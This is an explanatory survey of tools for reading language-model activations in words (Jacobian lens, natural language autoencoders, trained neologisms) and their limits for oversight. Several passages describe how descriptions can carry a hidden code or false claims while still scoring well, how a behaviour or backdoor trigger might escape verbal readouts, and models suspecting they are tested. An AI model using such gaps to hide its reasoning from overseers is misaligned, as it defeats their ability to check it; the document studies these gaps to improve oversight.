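A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. After the last layer, it multiplies its activation by a table of numbers, W_U, to give every token a score that determines how likely that token is to come next. An older technique, the logit lens, applies this last step to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The logit lens often works well in late layers but produces mostly gibberish in earlier ones, because the later layers change the coordinates in which the model stores information.

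Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how a small change in a middle layer affects the final one. A table called a Jacobian records how much each number at the final layer changes for a tiny change in each number at layer ℓ. They compute it for 1,000 passages of ordinary text and take the average:

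J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. E is the average over passages and over both positions. The reading for an activation h_ℓ is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This ranks the whole vocabulary, and the top few tokens serve as the description.

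Averaging matters because a neuron may have an unusual effect in any one passage. In the invented two-neuron layer, "The sea was blue" gave (3, 4) and "The invoice was late" gave (4, −3). Suppose that in one passage, raising the first neuron by 1 adds 0.2 to the later score for "blue", and raising the second by 1 adds 1.4. In another passage, the effects are 1.0 and 0.2. The second passage alone would give the invoice a score of 3.4 for "blue", almost as much as the sea's 3.8. The average of the two passages is (0.6, 0.8), which gives the sea 5 and the invoice 0. A real model has many more quirks to average out, but in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens built from only ten passages did better than the older lenses.

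Because the average covers later positions too, the lens can pick up words that the model never writes. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, gives an example using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to 24, before words like "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

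Reading a plausible word does not prove that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped one word's direction for another's. Given a sentence to complete about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "8". When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to "6".

### A small part with a large effect

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some mixture of the lens's directions can rebuild almost any activation, usually in many ways. To get a meaningful measure, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at once, usually no more than 25, and only with positive weights. The figure of 25 comes from the middle layers, where adding more directions typically helped no more than adding random ones. The researchers call the set of points that such mixtures can reach the J-space.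 Every activation has a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the set, and a remainder, so the J-space is not a separate compartment of the model, as its name might suggest.

By this measure, words cover very little of the model's activations. The J-space component accounted for at most about 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. To study individual concepts, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activation just before it answered a request to talk about a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the resulting vector's variance.

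Variance depends on squared length, so a component's share of the variance is smaller than its relative length. If a concept's vector has length 10 and its J-space component has length 2.5, the component is a quarter as long as the vector but has only 6.25 per cent of the variance (2.5² / 10² = 0.0625). *J-Space* also warns against reading the 10 per cent as a share of the model's dimensions or of its information.

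Two experiments compared the effects of the two parts. In the first, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another item, such as soccer with rugby, and counted the swap as a success if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. The second experiment used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the spider. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fit the new intermediate step became the most likely one.

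| What the researchers exchanged | Successful changes to verbal reports | Successful changes to two-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space component held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder affects the answers mostly by causing later layers to restore the J-space component. If researchers prevent that, the remainder has almost no effect.

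The lens selects directions by their average effect on later words, so part of its advantage in changing verbal reports follows from how it was built. The two-step questions are better evidence because the intermediate word appears in neither the question nor the answer. But the results apply only to some kinds of task. In another experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state as it read a Spanish passage. This changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

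Line length is a third example. Claude can continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width without any number appearing near the top of the lens's list, and swapping the numbers doesn't move the line breaks. When Claude is asked how long the lines are, numbers do appear, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. Claude evidently tracks the length in both cases, but uses a word-like form of it only when it has to report the length or reason about it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

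### Concepts that need more than one token

The lens has one direction for each token, so it can only show concepts that have a single-token name, which is a much stricter condition than having a word. "Blackmail" is an English word, but Claude's vocabulary splits it, and the lens shows only the fragment "black". "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues warn that if the key concept in a model's plan has no single-token name, it may not show up clearly, even if the model represents it.

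Some concepts may show up as a group of words. When the model read a list of animals, the lens soon filled with animal names, including some that the list had not reached yet. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model was representing the shared category through the names collectively. English has a word for that category, but a category without one might appear in a similar way. If a model used the Hanunóo category *latuy*, the lens might show "green", "wet", "fresh" and "juicy". An overseer would have to notice that the four words describe one category instead of four separate ideas. The lens gives little help with this because it does not show how words are related, even in a list as simple as "spider", "legs" and "eight".

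To reach longer names, Gurnee and colleagues built a second tool, the template lens. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each stopped just before one of those words would naturally appear. For each word w, they averaged the model's activations at the ends of its passages to get μ_w, and then computed a direction:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Subtracting μ, the average over all the passages, leaves what is distinctive about the moments before w. Σ describes how the activations normally vary, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable.

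The template lens showed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. On a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". On 126 two-step questions, the template lens did about equally well whether the intermediate word took one token or four, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the number of tokens increased. But the template lens sometimes skips an intermediate step and shows the final answer too early. Its vocabulary also has to be chosen in advance, so it cannot find a concept that nobody thought to include.

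A third version, the oracle lens, removes that restriction. It trains a language model to propose short phrases whose directions add up to something close to the activation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read code that would crash because it deleted keys, the labels under which values are stored, from a lookup table while looping over that table. One of the phrases was "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug well and is not in any dictionary. On average, the phrases explained 31 per cent of the variance. This is not directly comparable with the original lens's 10 per cent, because the researchers first rescaled the activations.

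The Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. In later layers its top words usually make sense, but Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret them at some positions. They don't know whether these readings come from noise in the averaging, from concepts without single-token names, or from something meaningful that they failed to recognize, and they have not studied these cases systematically. Anyone looking for unnamed concepts could start with these readings, but would first have to rule out noise.

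### Writing a description and rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder can describe an activation in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained the necessary information in some form.

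Training tries to minimize the average squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description, and AR(z) is what the reconstructor makes of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average every time. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gets this down to 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. This is a different test from the usual one for a feature's label, which measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active.

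Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, needed because the verbalizer has never encountered an activation in place of a word and initially produces nonsense. The researchers give Claude Opus 4.5 passages that break off at a random point and ask it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activations at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this stage, the autoencoder typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

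In the second stage, the two models train together. The verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them from the descriptions. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors, while reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors. The autoencoders in the paper reached reconstruction scores between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

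The main advantage is that researchers don't have to guess the concept first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to someone who had mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They began to suspect the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The concept of "a person writing in English whose first language is Russian" is easy to describe, even though English has no word for it.

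Gurnee and colleagues later gave the same transcript to an automated investigator using the Jacobian lens. It found no words specific to Russian before "vodka" and scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 9.9 for an investigator using the autoencoder. The scoring favoured the autoencoder because the correct answers came from its own findings, but the champagne test suggests that the lens did miss something real.

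Researchers can also use the descriptions to steer a model. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description from the end of the first line and replaced its references to rabbits and carrots with references to mice and cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the lines were odd. This suggests that the description captured at least part of what the model used to plan its rhyme.

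### False details in useful descriptions

Descriptions from these autoencoders often contain confabulations, which are confident statements with no basis in fact. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included a false reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims are usually related to the text's subject, as in this example. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

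The reconstructor was also tested as a way to detect false claims in descriptions. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to tell whether a particular claim was true. With more training, the reconstructions improved, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

All these checks concern the text the model was reading, which researchers can look up. They have no such record for a claim about the model's own state, such as that it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested that claim indirectly, by rewriting the prompts in 11 sets of tests to look more like ordinary requests. In every set, the descriptions then mentioned testing less often or no more often than before, although several of the differences could be due to chance. Gurnee and colleagues compared the autoencoder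 with a score based on how highly the Jacobian lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation". A position where the autoencoder had flagged suspicion scored higher than one where it had not in about 85 per cent of comparisons. Checks like these are possible because "being tested" is a familiar idea, and people know what should make a model more or less likely to suspect it. They would be much harder to design for a concept nobody has.

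### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee true descriptions

The loss only compares one list of numbers with another, so the text must carry information between the two models but doesn't have to be readable to a person. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "rabbit" whenever an activation concerned mice, and "mouse" whenever it concerned rabbits. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn the swap, and the loss would be as low as with correct labels. Nonsense that carried the same information would work equally well. In some early experiments without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start and a penalty during training to keep the text readable.

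To look for a hidden code, they reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes should have ruined the reconstruction if the information had been hidden in spelling or word order, but the score fell only slightly. This is good evidence against simple codes like these. The test could still miss the exchange of "rabbit" and "mouse", because a translator would turn "rabbit" into *lapin* and the reconstructor might still take it to mean a mouse.

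Researchers outside Anthropic later showed how serious the problem can be. They used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the descriptions in the warm start. For one autoencoder, they told Claude to make every statement in these descriptions false. Another model then judged whether the claims in the finished descriptions were true of the text.

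| Warm-start descriptions | Variance explained after the warm start | Variance explained at the end | True claims after the warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one's descriptions contained almost nothing true. Even the normal autoencoder's descriptions became less truthful as its score rose. One likely reason false descriptions still allowed good reconstruction is that they usually quoted the last token correctly, even when Claude was told to lie, and this token is very informative. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token still reached 0.67.

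Training did remove some kinds of error. When the researchers added a sentence to every warm-start description saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. The descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without giving the reconstructor any information. A false statement that varies with the activation can still carry information, so training creates less pressure to remove it.

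Qwen2.5-7B is a weak model by current standards, and the descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 were far more accurate. About 64 per cent of their claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent about names and 24 per cent about details. Yet this autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either Qwen autoencoder. Variance explained is therefore a poor guide to which descriptions an overseer should believe.

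This is a particular problem for unnamed concepts because a verbalizer can use only existing words. If rebuilding an activation requires such a concept, the verbalizer may learn to use a familiar phrase as a signal for it. The reconstructor would decode the signal correctly, so the score would be high. But the overseer would read the phrase in its ordinary sense, much as Brazilians took *txai* to mean "brother", and would have no reason to think that anything was missing.

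### What the unexplained variance might be

If words cover only a tenth of an activation, the other nine-tenths could be any of at least four things, so we can't conclude from the figures that it consists of thoughts people could not have.

Much of it may be concepts that have names but that the model stores in another form. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in the past tense and had it predict the next word. It kept to the past tense, although "past" did not appear near the top of the lens's list. In a related test, a past-tense sentence moved a separate detector for tense by six standard deviations, but "past" was still far down the list. Gurnee and colleagues also examined features from sparse autoencoders. Excluding those that simply prepare the next token, no more than about 15 per cent belonged to the J-space at any layer. Those outside it included one for the first digit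 of a page range in a citation and one for the variable in a loop that counts down, which can both be described even though neither has a one-word name.

A description may also miss part of a model's state because it is too short to include every detail. "A brick house with two chimneys" leaves out the position of every brick, although each position is easy to state. Similarly, a description of a few hundred tokens has to omit much of what a list of thousands of numbers contains. If a longer description explains more of the variance, the shorter one left out something that words can express.

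The tools also introduce errors. The Jacobian lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single average, and a reconstructor may fail to rebuild an activation even from an excellent description. For Gemma 3 27B, the autoencoder left 62 per cent of the variance unexplained after the warm start and 29 per cent after a further day and a half of training. The available words hadn't changed, so more than half of the variance that the descriptions at first seemed unable to capture could be conveyed in text, though some of it may have been conveyed in a private code.

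It would be reasonable to suspect an unnamed concept only after allowing for these three explanations. Researchers could then subtract the rebuilt activation from the original and search the remainder with the methods for finding features without labels. A promising candidate would recur across training runs, change the model's behaviour more than matched random directions do, and still be missing from longer descriptions. Its share of the variance would matter much less. The J-space component accounts for only 6 or 7 per cent of a concept's variance but most of its influence on what the model reports, so the 20 per cent that the best natural language autoencoders leave out could also contain something important.

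Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model cannot put some of its own information into words. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other tools can detect it, and the researchers are unsure whether an autoencoder would find it. But the trigger might be as simple as a particular date, which anyone who knew it could describe. A model's failure to describe something is therefore weak evidence that people lack the concept.

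## Coining new words for model concepts

A tool that describes activations in existing words has to fit an unnamed concept into familiar phrases, and an overseer may never notice that the fit is poor. Hewitt and colleagues regard interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines, and they propose coining new words, or neologisms, for ideas that only one side has. Researchers have since trained such words into language models and asked the models what the words mean. The words work well as instructions to a model, but there is much less evidence that they help people understand the model's concepts.

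### Why a new word might help

Words that survive in a language are usually neither too specific nor too general. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because it would almost never come up, while "thing" comes up constantly and conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues think researchers face the same choice when they describe a neural network. A full list of the network's calculations is exact but too long to use, and a record of its inputs and outputs is too coarse to predict what it will do next. They hope new words would fall in between, as "doomscroll" and "vibe" have. Colour vocabularies do seem to strike such a balance, but many speakers use those words and pass them on. A word that one research team trains hasn't been through that process, so it could easily be too narrow or too vague to be useful.

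A word also combines easily with other words. Anyone who knows "house" can make sense of "houseboat" and "courthouse". Suppose an overseer had a word, good_M, for a model's concept of a good answer, and found that the concept matched the human one except that it favoured long answers. The overseer could then ask for a short good_M answer. Rissman and colleagues' experiment with clues supports part of this argument, since people communicated a category less accurately when their language had no word for it.

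Hewitt and colleagues also argue that new words help guard against confirmation bias. Researchers enjoy finding familiar ideas in networks, and a label like "sentiment neuron" makes it easy to stop looking once they have. A new word has no meaning at first, so researchers can see that they still have to work out what it means. The case of *mana* suggests that this protection is limited, since scholars kept the foreign word but still gave it their own meaning.

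Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They expect a new word to succeed only when the concept is just beyond what people already know. They take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on learning with help. Until someone learns the concept, its name is only a label, like "neuron 1383".

### How to train a word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) developed the proposal into a method and tested it on Gemma 3 4B. A language model first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per token. The researchers add a row for a new token, such as "~short", and fill it with the vector of an existing word unrelated to the concept. They freeze every other number in the model.

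Next they add "Give me a ~short answer" to ordinary questions and pair each question with two replies. The chosen reply shows the concept, and the rejected reply is typical of what the model would otherwise write. Training adjusts only the new vector until the model favours the chosen replies. Anyone can then use the word in a prompt, and the model behaves exactly as it did before when the word is absent.

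For each of seven concepts, the researchers used 2,100 training examples, made from 700 questions with three sets of replies each. A stronger model wrote the chosen replies by following a plain English instruction, such as "Be as concise as possible."

Let r(y) be the change since the start of training in the log-probability of a reply y, given the prompt. If y_c is the chosen reply and y_r the rejected one, training minimizes the average of

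L = −log σ(β[r(y_c) − r(y_r)]) − log σ(β r(y_c)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how quickly the benefit levels off. The first term rewards a growing preference for the chosen reply over the rejected one. The second rewards making the chosen reply more probable than it was at the start. (The original paper prints a plus sign where the first term needs a minus. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, give the version with the minus.)

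An example with β = 0.2 shows why the second term is necessary:

| Situation | r(y_c) | r(y_r) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Chosen reply more probable, rejected reply less | 5 | −5 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Both replies less probable | −5 | −15 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 1.44 |

The first term is the same in the last two rows because the gap between the replies has grown by the same amount. But in the last row, the model has become worse at writing the replies it was supposed to learn. This happened in early experiments, and the model's text became incoherent. A simpler loss that only makes the chosen replies more probable closed 70 per cent of the gap to the training behaviour on average, compared with 92 per cent for the full version.

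### How well the words control a model

The share of the gap that a new word closes is (x − b)/(t − b), where b is the model's usual score, t is the training replies' score, and x is the model's score when the prompt includes the word. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training replies for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2, so a word that brought the average down to 22 would close about half the gap.

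On 100 new questions, six of the seven words closed between 95 and 105 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training replies. These words made Gemma write briefly, answer in one sentence, overuse the word "like", flatter the user, refuse to answer, or answer incorrectly. The seventh word, for long text, closed only 36 per cent of the gap, which ran from an average of 778 words in Gemma's usual answers to 1,512 in the training replies. A long description in ordinary English closed 39 per cent, so it may be hard to get such a small model to write at that length.

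The words can also stand for odder concepts. In a test on five concepts from a public benchmark, including references to islands and forms of the word "write", four of the new words did about as well as the training replies or better. Prompts that asked for two concepts at once were harder, and words trained with a single sentence pattern closed only 52 per cent of the gap on average. Training for longer, with more varied sentences, raised this to 76 per cent.

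A trained vector is not always necessary either. For five of the seven concepts, Hewitt and colleagues instead put ten examples of the concept in the prompt, along with a made-up name for it. With this method, Gemma closed 46 per cent of the gap, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger Google model, closed 96 per cent. The trained words may therefore compensate for a weakness of small models.

### The "lack" answer

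The researchers trained a word for single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms to test whether it could treat the word as an ordinary one. The reply at first looked like a failure. It described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed synonyms including "no", "absence", "zero", "void" and "lack".

None of these means "single-sentence". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, the team at first counted this as a negative result. Then they tried one of the synonyms, adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions without any trained word. When asked this way for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and finished with "Repeat." Its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65 per cent of the gap by the measure above.

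The word also worked on two Gemini models that did not have the trained vector. Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its recipe in a few clipped phrases. According to the blog post, "lack" described the trained word better than "single-sentence" did, because asking for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone.

Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a *machine-only synonym*, meaning that it looks odd or unrelated to people but reliably causes the same behaviour in a model. "Lack" is a mild example, because an English speaker guessing what a "lack answer" was might well say an answer with a lot missing. The transfer to Gemini is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Google makes both families of models and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied replies for the training examples. Still, Gemma's etymology was false, so anyone judging its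 reply by whether the explanation was true would have rejected a synonym that worked.

### Testing a description by using it

Asking a model what a trained word means is called *self-verbalization*. The answers may be entirely made up, so Hewitt and colleagues test them by *plug-in evaluation*. They replace the trained word in a prompt with the model's description of it and measure whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

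They tested single-word synonyms and longer descriptions. To get the descriptions, they gave Gemma a twelve-prompt questionnaire, which included a request to describe what ~short responses are like. The researchers wrote the opening words of each reply so that it would address the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the answers with answers to nearly the same questions without the new word, then condensed Gemma's original answers into one instruction. The percentages show how much of the gap each version closed.

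| Concept | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description | Trained word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 86 | 86 | 98 | 98 |
| Short text | 36 | 58 | 110 | 105 |
| Refusal | 23 | 44 | 76 | 95 |
| Flattery | 17 | 33 | 100 | 103 |
| Wrong answers | 13 | 24 | 127 | 103 |
| Using "like" | 2 | 5 | 32 | 103 |
| Long text | −1 | 24 | 39 | 36 |
| Average | 25 | 39 | 83 | 92 |

The long descriptions do impressively well, considering that nobody trained Gemma to describe anything. The synonyms do less well, and much of their average comes from "statement", Gemma's first synonym for the single-sentence word, which closed 86 per cent of the gap. Without it, the first synonyms average 15 per cent.

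Many of the synonyms also seem to come from the word each vector was copied from at the start of training. The word for short text began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for using "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Because these are synonyms for the starting words, they are weak evidence of what the vectors learned afterwards. The starting word can also have an effect by itself, since asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27 per cent of the gap for short text. Researchers would want to train the word again from several different starting points before treating an odd synonym as a discovery about a model's concepts.

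A long description can also pass the test and still mislead an overseer. The description for wrong answers scored 127 per cent, better than the training replies. It is an instruction to reply with a random word or string of random characters, avoid complete sentences, and add spelling mistakes. The training replies came from an instruction to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. Gibberish counts as a wrong answer, so the description passes, but an overseer who read it would expect nonsense and might not watch for fluent falsehoods.

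Plug-in evaluation has an advantage over the reconstruction scores of natural language autoencoders, which a private code can inflate. In the plug-in test, the model reads the description as ordinary text, so the words have to work with the meanings they already have for the model. They may not have the same meanings for people. "Lack", for example, would pass the test but mislead most readers. Passing is therefore good evidence that a description works as an instruction, but only weak evidence that a person who reads it will know what to expect.

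### Concepts that people did not specify

All seven concepts and the benchmark concepts began as English instructions. The experiments show that a vector can encode a meaning people already had and that a model can recover part of it. For oversight, the important case is a concept that originates in the model, and two of the experiments come closer to that.

In the first, from their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained good_M to stand for a model's own idea of a good answer. Gemma 2B, an older and smaller model, wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and scored every answer from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer to each question became the chosen reply and the lowest-scoring one the rejected reply. After training, Gemma's answers averaged 3.8 by its own scoring when it was asked for something "extremely good_M", and 3.2 when it was asked for something "extremely not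 good_M". Asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, it wrote an effusive one, but when asked for an "extremely not good_M" one, it refused to provide unsafe recipes. Gemma had often scored refusals lowest, so its training on good_M apparently carried over to "not good_M", which it had not been trained on.

A difference of 0.6 points is small, although it may have been limited because Gemma gives almost everything a 4. More importantly, the experiment compared the new word with its own negation, so it doesn't show how much of the difference the ordinary word "good" would have made. The concept good_M is interesting where it differs from the human idea of a good answer, and the only such differences the experiment revealed were a preference for rich language and a preference against refusals.

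The second experiment, in the later paper, used a concept that is harder to put into words. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together: one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers in them, and one, "likely", for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. A qualifying answer had to be about 3 per cent more probable per byte, on average. People can state this rule, but they can't tell by reading an answer whether it qualifies. Gemma produced qualifying answers 67 per cent of the time when a prompt used the trained word, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt gave five examples instead.

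The catch is that short answers tend to qualify as well. The results for different requests help to separate the two.

| Words used in the request | Answers that were short | Answers that Gemini found more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 72% |
| Likely | 63% | 67% |
| Numerical | 5% | 10% |
| Numerical and likely | 4% | 24% |

Asking for a short answer worked at least as well as asking for a likely one, so brevity may account for much of what the word "likely" came to mean in training. The last two rows are better evidence that it means something more, because adding "likely" to a request for numbers more than doubled the share of probable answers without making more of them short. The additional meaning is unknown. The experiment tested whether the word could control Gemma, and it didn't teach anyone to recognize a likely answer.

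### Follow-up work

Park and colleagues repeated the basic method on another model, Mistral 7B, with one word for answers of under 50 words and another, "~kidmode", for answers suited to schoolchildren. The words closed 95.5 and 69.2 per cent of the gap, respectively. Giving the model the plain instructions that had produced the training data closed 94.8 and 85.7 per cent, which suggests that a trained word adds little when a good description already exists.

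When a request combined the two words, it still closed 84.5 per cent of the gap for shortness, but the figure for "~kidmode" fell to 23.4 per cent. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe "~kidmode" answers, it sometimes made up words, including "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", and explained the second as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write "~kidmode" itself, which the model had never had to do in training, rather than new names for the concept.

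Researchers can also directly train tokens to work in combination. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one token for each of several behaviours, such as answering in French or in 10 to 50 words. They then froze those tokens and trained another to mean "and", using pairs of behaviours. The "and" token also worked with behaviours that had not appeared in its training, and with three behaviours at once. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) use new tokens to add skills to a model without changing its weights. In both projects, people choose what each token should mean.

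Research on subliminal learning comes closest to working in the opposite direction. If researchers tell a model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats too, even though the numbers have no visible connection to cats. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to put the hidden preference into words. They replaced a frozen model's opening instructions with 128 vectors, which they trained to make the model predict the numbers as well as possible. Then they asked the model to repeat its instructions. To avoid vague replies, they built up the text one sentence at a time and kept the versions that best predicted the numbers.

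The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also asked the model to put trained vectors into words did so in 7 of 20. Seven other ways of searching for a suitable text, which did not ask the model about trained vectors, never named it. A model's description of its own trained vectors can therefore reveal something people could not have found by reading the data.

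However, an instruction had produced the numbers, so the method had a text to recover. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, no other instruction would predict the numbers as well. In another experiment, they gave the first model its preference by steering instead of an instruction, and the method worked much less reliably. In about a third of these runs, the candidates included a text that named the animal, but the search selected one that didn't. Some descriptions in the study also included made-up details, such as a warning about being judgmental about carbs in a description of a hidden tendency to flatter. An unnamed concept would be more like the steered case, because there might be no short text that fits it.

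Image models give another reason for caution. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports on learned tokens that help a model find objects in specialized pictures, such as aerial photographs and medical scans. When the researchers asked the model what such a token meant, it gave the word that training had started from, much as Gemma did with "single". They got better descriptions by having the model describe the objects in each training picture and then summarize its answers. But this procedure scored 12.2 on the detection test without the learned tokens, and including them added only 0.3. The tokens themselves scored 14.2 when used directly, so the descriptions left out most of what the tokens had learned.

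### Whether names help people learn

None of these experiments had people learn a concept using its new word. But psychologists have studied whether names help people learn unfamiliar categories, and their findings bear on whether coining words for model concepts is worthwhile.

In *Language Is Not Just for Talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) had people imagine meeting aliens and learn which kind to approach and which to avoid. Everyone saw the aliens, made a choice and found out whether it was right. Some participants then also received a nonsense name for that kind of alien. These participants learned the categories faster, even though the names were redundant because the feedback had already shown which kind it was. In a follow-up, learning a nonverbal association with each kind of alien did not help in the same way, so the benefit seems to depend on having a name and cannot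 come just from having one more fact to remember.

This is encouraging for neologisms, because even a meaningless name helped people hold on to a distinction they were already learning. But the name always came with examples and feedback, and it could not have taught the distinction by itself. An overseer who receives only the word good_M is in a much worse position than one who also sees a few dozen pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

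Having names for a category's features also helps people learn it. In *Finding Categories through Words*, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) ran seven experiments in which people learned categories that depended on colours or shapes. The categories had the same structure, but some used features that were easy to name in English and others used features that were hard to name. People learned faster and more accurately when the features were easy to name. Zettersten and Lupyan suggest that short names make it easier to form a hypothesis. "It's about the red ones" is easy to think of and test, whereas a guess about a certain pinkish purple is harder to keep in mind.

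If the same is true of model concepts, the ones that most need a new word will also be the hardest to learn, because their parts may have no names either. Overseers could then try naming the parts first. Chess players would find it much harder to explain a combination of a fork and a pin if they had no word for either.

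## Teaching people a machine concept through examples

Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts without being given names or explanations for them. They saw chess positions and the moves AlphaZero would play, and had to work out what the positions had in common. All four did better afterwards. This is some of the best evidence that people can learn a concept taken from inside a machine, though it is weaker than it first appears.

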